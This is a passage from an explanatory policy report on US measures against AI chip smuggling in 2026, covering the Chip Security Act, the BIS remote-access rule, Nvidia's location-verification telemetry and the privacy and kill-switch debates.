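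On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The House's final version includes the Chip Security Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). That version also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days. As of 9 December, Congress had not passed the bill.

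The most detailed account of the requirements is the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the House defence bill on 28 June. Negotiators may have changed details since then. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that anyone exports or transfers to or within a foreign country. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It could be any of the following:

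- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of them or another body that Commerce considers reliable
- location checks that time a chip's reply to a landmark server
- another method that Commerce judges good enough

A US cloud company could therefore comply without any telemetry from its chips. Commerce may also vary the requirements by region and company, so it could demand location checks in Malaysia and accept audits in Norway.

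The timetable depends on when the act becomes law. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the deadlines in the June text would be:

| Step | Time after signing | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it recommends | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rules, and a mechanism for every covered chip | 1 year | End of 2027 |
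| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | Up to 2 years after the assessment | End of 2030 |

Rehman criticises this pace and notes that the original bill gave Commerce 180 days, rather than a year, to require the first mechanisms. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An operator that knows the date of an audit can return its chips to the building beforehand.

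The June text barely addresses what a missing report means. The March version that Rehman quotes required Commerce to write a rule under which companies must report every failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including signs of tampering. Under the June version, the final rule "may include" such a requirement. Without it, an exporter whose chips stopped replying might have no duty to tell anyone.

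The registry is optional too. Commerce "may" record each exported chip's location and end-user, and may require designers, sellers, distributors and others in the supply chain to supply the information. Without this record, Commerce could not account for all the exported chips. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because it could help verify a treaty later.

Even a compulsory record would leave many chips out. The requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so a chip already abroad would not be covered until its next transfer. The text also says that it does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. That is reasonable for an anti-smuggling law, but a treaty would also have to cover American data centres. Commerce can waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and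 if its other powers have not dealt with competition from large numbers of foreign chips outside the system. To do so, it must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

A breach of the act would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the government could apply existing penalties, but it would have few new staff to find breaches. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which assessed the March version, estimated that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would need ten more full-time-equivalent employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Their work would include writing rules, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. At the rates in the earlier example, 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 2,400 unexplained silences a year. Investigating each for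 two days would take 4,800 working days, more than twice what ten people could do even if they did nothing else.

### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company does not need to smuggle chips if it can rent them abroad. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close this route. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing controls on remote access further into line with those on physical shipments.

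The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The rule also applies to later changes of use, so a data centre cannot import chips for local customers and then rent them to a Chinese company without a licence. Data centres that already provided such access have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

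"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 16,000 units, and the limit equals about 750 H100s. At 40% of full speed, they would take about 386 days to do 10²⁵ operations.

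The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which are networked to work as a whole. A Chinese company might therefore rent just under 750 H100s from each of four unlinked data centres. Together the chips would do 10²⁵ operations in about 97 days, although slow connections between the sites would make it harder to train a single model. Signed lists of neighbouring chips and switches could help BIS determine whether two sites were unlinked.

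Telemetry is much less useful for the rest of the rule, which depends on who owns the customer and what the exporter knew. The rule is the same whether the customer trains a model or uses one to answer questions.

The same rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying US-headquartered buyers are exempt. Licensing lets BIS ask for location checks before a sale. One Nvidia partner with customers in Malaysia told Martin that if a promise to use Fleet Intelligence helped get approval, "we're going to do it".

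### Nvidia's new requirement

Nvidia's 30 November requirement that neoclouds outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence could start producing reports before the Chip Security Act does. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, reports that the service's records feed into BIS audits and that Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both its chief executive, Huang, and the board.

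The roughly 100,000 GPUs already in the service are a serious test of the software but only about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. The new requirement will raise that share, though it does not cover American cloud companies or foreign companies that buy chips only for their own use. A smuggler's shell company might claim to be buying for its own use.

Nvidia also has fewer ways than a government to respond to a missing report. It can ask for an explanation, send its own staff if the customer lets them in, and refuse to sell the customer more chips. A growing cloud company has strong reason to fear a refusal, but a shell company that planned to make only one purchase has none.

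The American measures leave different gaps:

| Measure | Which chip | Where it is | Who uses it | What work it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June text | Depends on the mechanism | Whether it has gone to a forbidden country | Optional record of the end-user | Not checked |
| Remote-access rule | Not checked | Licences for five more countries | Where large customers have their headquarters | Not checked |
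| Nvidia's requirement | Signed evidence on Blackwell and Vera Rubin; otherwise the host's word | Estimated from reply delays and server data | The cloud company, but not its customers | Unsigned readings of activity |

These measures mainly verify a chip's identity and location. A regulator could not use any of them to find out whether a registered chip in a permitted country was training a forbidden model. A law against smuggling does not need to detect such training, but these measures are not proof that governments can already verify a limit on training.

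### The dispute over feasibility

When lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, they said the technology it required already existed. The industry's trade groups disagreed. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and others asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before legislating, Transformer reported. In March 2026, the association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

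Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill and once designed chips as a physicist, says that Nvidia took a different view in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) summarises his 12 November interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he said that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster's account would be weak evidence on its own, because he wants the bill to pass.

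Other evidence also makes it hard to argue that basic location verification is infeasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that location checks in software are "technically feasible to develop", and adds that prototypes already work on H100s. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated such a feature before releasing it. Nvidia now requires customers to use a tool that it says verifies the location of their products.

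The association's "untested" is easier to defend. Nvidia has tested its service on customers that chose to install it, but nobody has published a test of how well it resists an owner trying to defeat it. Much of the argument is about whether the law requires a service that works for willing customers or one that withstands deceptive owners. The June text partly favors the industry, because it requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the act becomes law, and gives Commerce 210 days to study them first. It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

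A check that uses existing keys does not need a new chip design, which also weakens some critics' objection that new designs take two to three years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that implementation could take as little as six months.

### Is telemetry a back door?

In the summer of 2025, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to discuss American plans for location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported the meeting the same week a US official confirmed that the US government was exploring such tracking.

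According to a quotation discussed in the reader comments on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the Chinese side claimed that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The readers were sceptical, and one asked how a GPU that sits inside a computer and does not handle its own networking could receive a shutdown command.

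Nvidia denied the accusation and argued against adding such features in future, because hackers could exploit them. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company's statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Supporters of location checks reply that reading information from a chip is different from controlling it.

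The objection that telemetry is a back door combines several claims, and the reply answers some of them better than others.

**Telemetry sends information about a chip to an outsider.** This is true of any verification system, and the information can be sensitive even if reporting is read-only, meaning nobody can send a command back. For example, a list of every large cluster in a country, with its size and address, would be useful to a foreign military planner. Owners have to weigh this disclosure, and can reduce it by limiting what the reports contain.

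**A program that sends a chip's location could also send the customer's data.** This concern has a fairly strong answer for software like Fleet Intelligence's agent, because anyone can read its code and the owner can watch its traffic. A timed reply to a nonce needs very few bytes, so an owner could limit the channel to that amount. The answer is weaker for closed firmware, because an outsider cannot tell whether the firmware hides extra information in a signature or in the timing of its responses.

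Location checks can work without a kill switch, as Transformer also points out. The chip receives a nonce, which is only a number to sign, and it can answer without having any function that lets the sender stop a program. The code that handles the nonce could contain a flaw, as any code could, but a small, public piece of code is easier to check than most of what already runs on a server.

**A maker could add a shutdown function later.** Read-only telemetry does not prevent this. Nvidia can already sign new firmware for its chips. Today an owner who distrusts an update can refuse to install it, but if a verifier rejected outdated firmware, the owner would have to install the update, whatever it contained, or fail the check. Independent review of each version before it becomes compulsory would help, provided the reviewers could see the source code.

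**A government could use the information to control chips.** The bill's history supports this concern. Reuters reported that Foster originally planned to pair tracking with rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Newsroom America reports that he intends to propose licences for operating advanced GPUs in the new year. The June text includes a statement that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. This is weaker than a ban because the text also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers.

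A GPU's maker could gain some control without a kill switch by revoking the chip's certificate. The chip would still run, but customers who use confidential computing would no longer trust it with their secrets. For a cloud company that sells confidential computing, this could be almost as bad as a shutdown.

Fleet Intelligence and location checks can be read-only, so they need not contain a kill switch. That does not guarantee that such a system will stay read-only or that its readings are harmless. The read-only argument also does not apply to chips that need a regularly renewed licence, or to enclosures that destroy a chip when someone tampers with them. Supporters of those designs should defend remote control openly instead of relying on the case for telemetry.

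Technical arguments may not persuade China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's reaction in July, when American lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defence bill. Buyers elsewhere may also prefer chips that do not report to anyone. Transformer noted that a tracking mandate could push foreign governments towards suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei's chips were still well behind in quality and volume.

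### Who should receive the reports

| Recipient | Conflict of interest | Access to trade secrets | Acceptability abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | It profits from selling to the companies it checks | Knows the chip already; would learn how its customers use it | Tolerable to many customers, but not to a rival state |
| A regulator | No sales to lose, but it may have intelligence or trade aims | Could learn the size and layout of foreign companies' clusters | Poor where the regulator is a foreign government |
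| An independent body | Depends on who pays for it and appoints its staff | Limited by its rules, if outsiders can audit it | Potentially best, if both sides help to run it |

The maker is the easiest choice because it has the keys, the reference manifests and the software, but it also has the most to lose from an unwelcome finding. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, observes that Nvidia grew rich without knowing where its chips went. In 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026, after prosecutors had begun investigating whether the Nvidia customer Megaspeed was involved in smuggling, Huang accepted before the Senate that smuggling happens. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Even without lying, a maker can protect its interests by setting a generous deadline for chips that fail to report, or by accepting a large customer's explanation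 without sending anyone to check.

The readings are also commercially valuable to the maker. A maker that sees every customer's utilisation can tell which customers will soon need more chips, and how badly. A cloud company negotiating a price would prefer to keep that information private.

A regulator has no such sales to protect, and it can impose penalties, which the other recipients cannot. But a Malaysian company may not want a US agency to hold a live inventory of its data centre, and Malaysia's government may object too. Some countries also have laws that keep certain data inside their borders. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would have to explain how its rules would apply in those countries and be flexible where necessary. Sending the reports to Nvidia first does not solve the problem if BIS then uses them in its audits. A customer should assume that both organisations can see whatever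 it sends.

An independent body would separate verification from both chip sales and espionage. CSET recommended that BIS certify such an operator for landmark servers, and the June text allows one, since Commerce can accept statements from any entity it finds reliable. But China would still see a body that answers to BIS as American. For a treaty, each side would probably want its own staff inside the body and its own copy of the evidence. The body would also attract hackers because it would hold information about many companies.

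For export controls, an independent body should probably receive the reports, while the maker supplies the certificates and manifests and the regulator hears only about the failures. The maker could not then ignore a missing report, and the regulator would not see the details of compliant companies. Funding the body through a fee on each chip would be safer than relying on voluntary contributions from the companies it checks.

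### What the reports could leave out

Who receives the reports matters less if they contain only the data needed to answer a particular question, a practice called data minimisation. To check for smuggling, a verifier needs to know which chip responded, when, and whether it was in a permitted location. The verifier does not need the chip's temperature, its utilisation or the name of the customer who rented it.

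Fleet Intelligence sends activity readings once a minute by default, so 10,000 GPUs send 14.4 million sets of readings a day. A location check could instead produce one signed answer per chip per day, or 10,000 a day in total. The independent body could then tell the regulator only that 9,987 chips were in permitted countries and which 13 had missed their deadline.

The registry could also hide details such as a site's address by storing only a hash, computed from the address and a random number that the operator keeps secret. If a chip at that site went silent, the operator would have to reveal both, and the regulator could confirm that the address had not changed since registration. The random number prevents the regulator from finding the address before then by hashing the address of every known data centre and looking for a match.

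Some disclosure is unavoidable. A landmark server obtains the chip's internet address and its maximum distance from the server, so whoever runs the landmarks will know roughly where every chip is. Even totals show when a company expands, and averaging a company's figures across a country conceals little if the company has only one site there.

Minimisation also limits what the verifier can detect. If it receives only a yes or no, it cannot notice that a chip's replies have been arriving later and later, or that 50 chips in the same building stopped replying on the same night. The operator or the independent body should therefore keep the full records for a fixed period and open them when a chip misses its deadline.

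Checks on what kind of work the chips are doing are harder to reconcile with privacy because they need detailed readings. One option is to run the classifier at the operator's site and send out only its result, but that depends on signed readings, which today's chips cannot supply. A law that requires only location checks can limit collection to very little data, and operators have good reason to insist on that limit.
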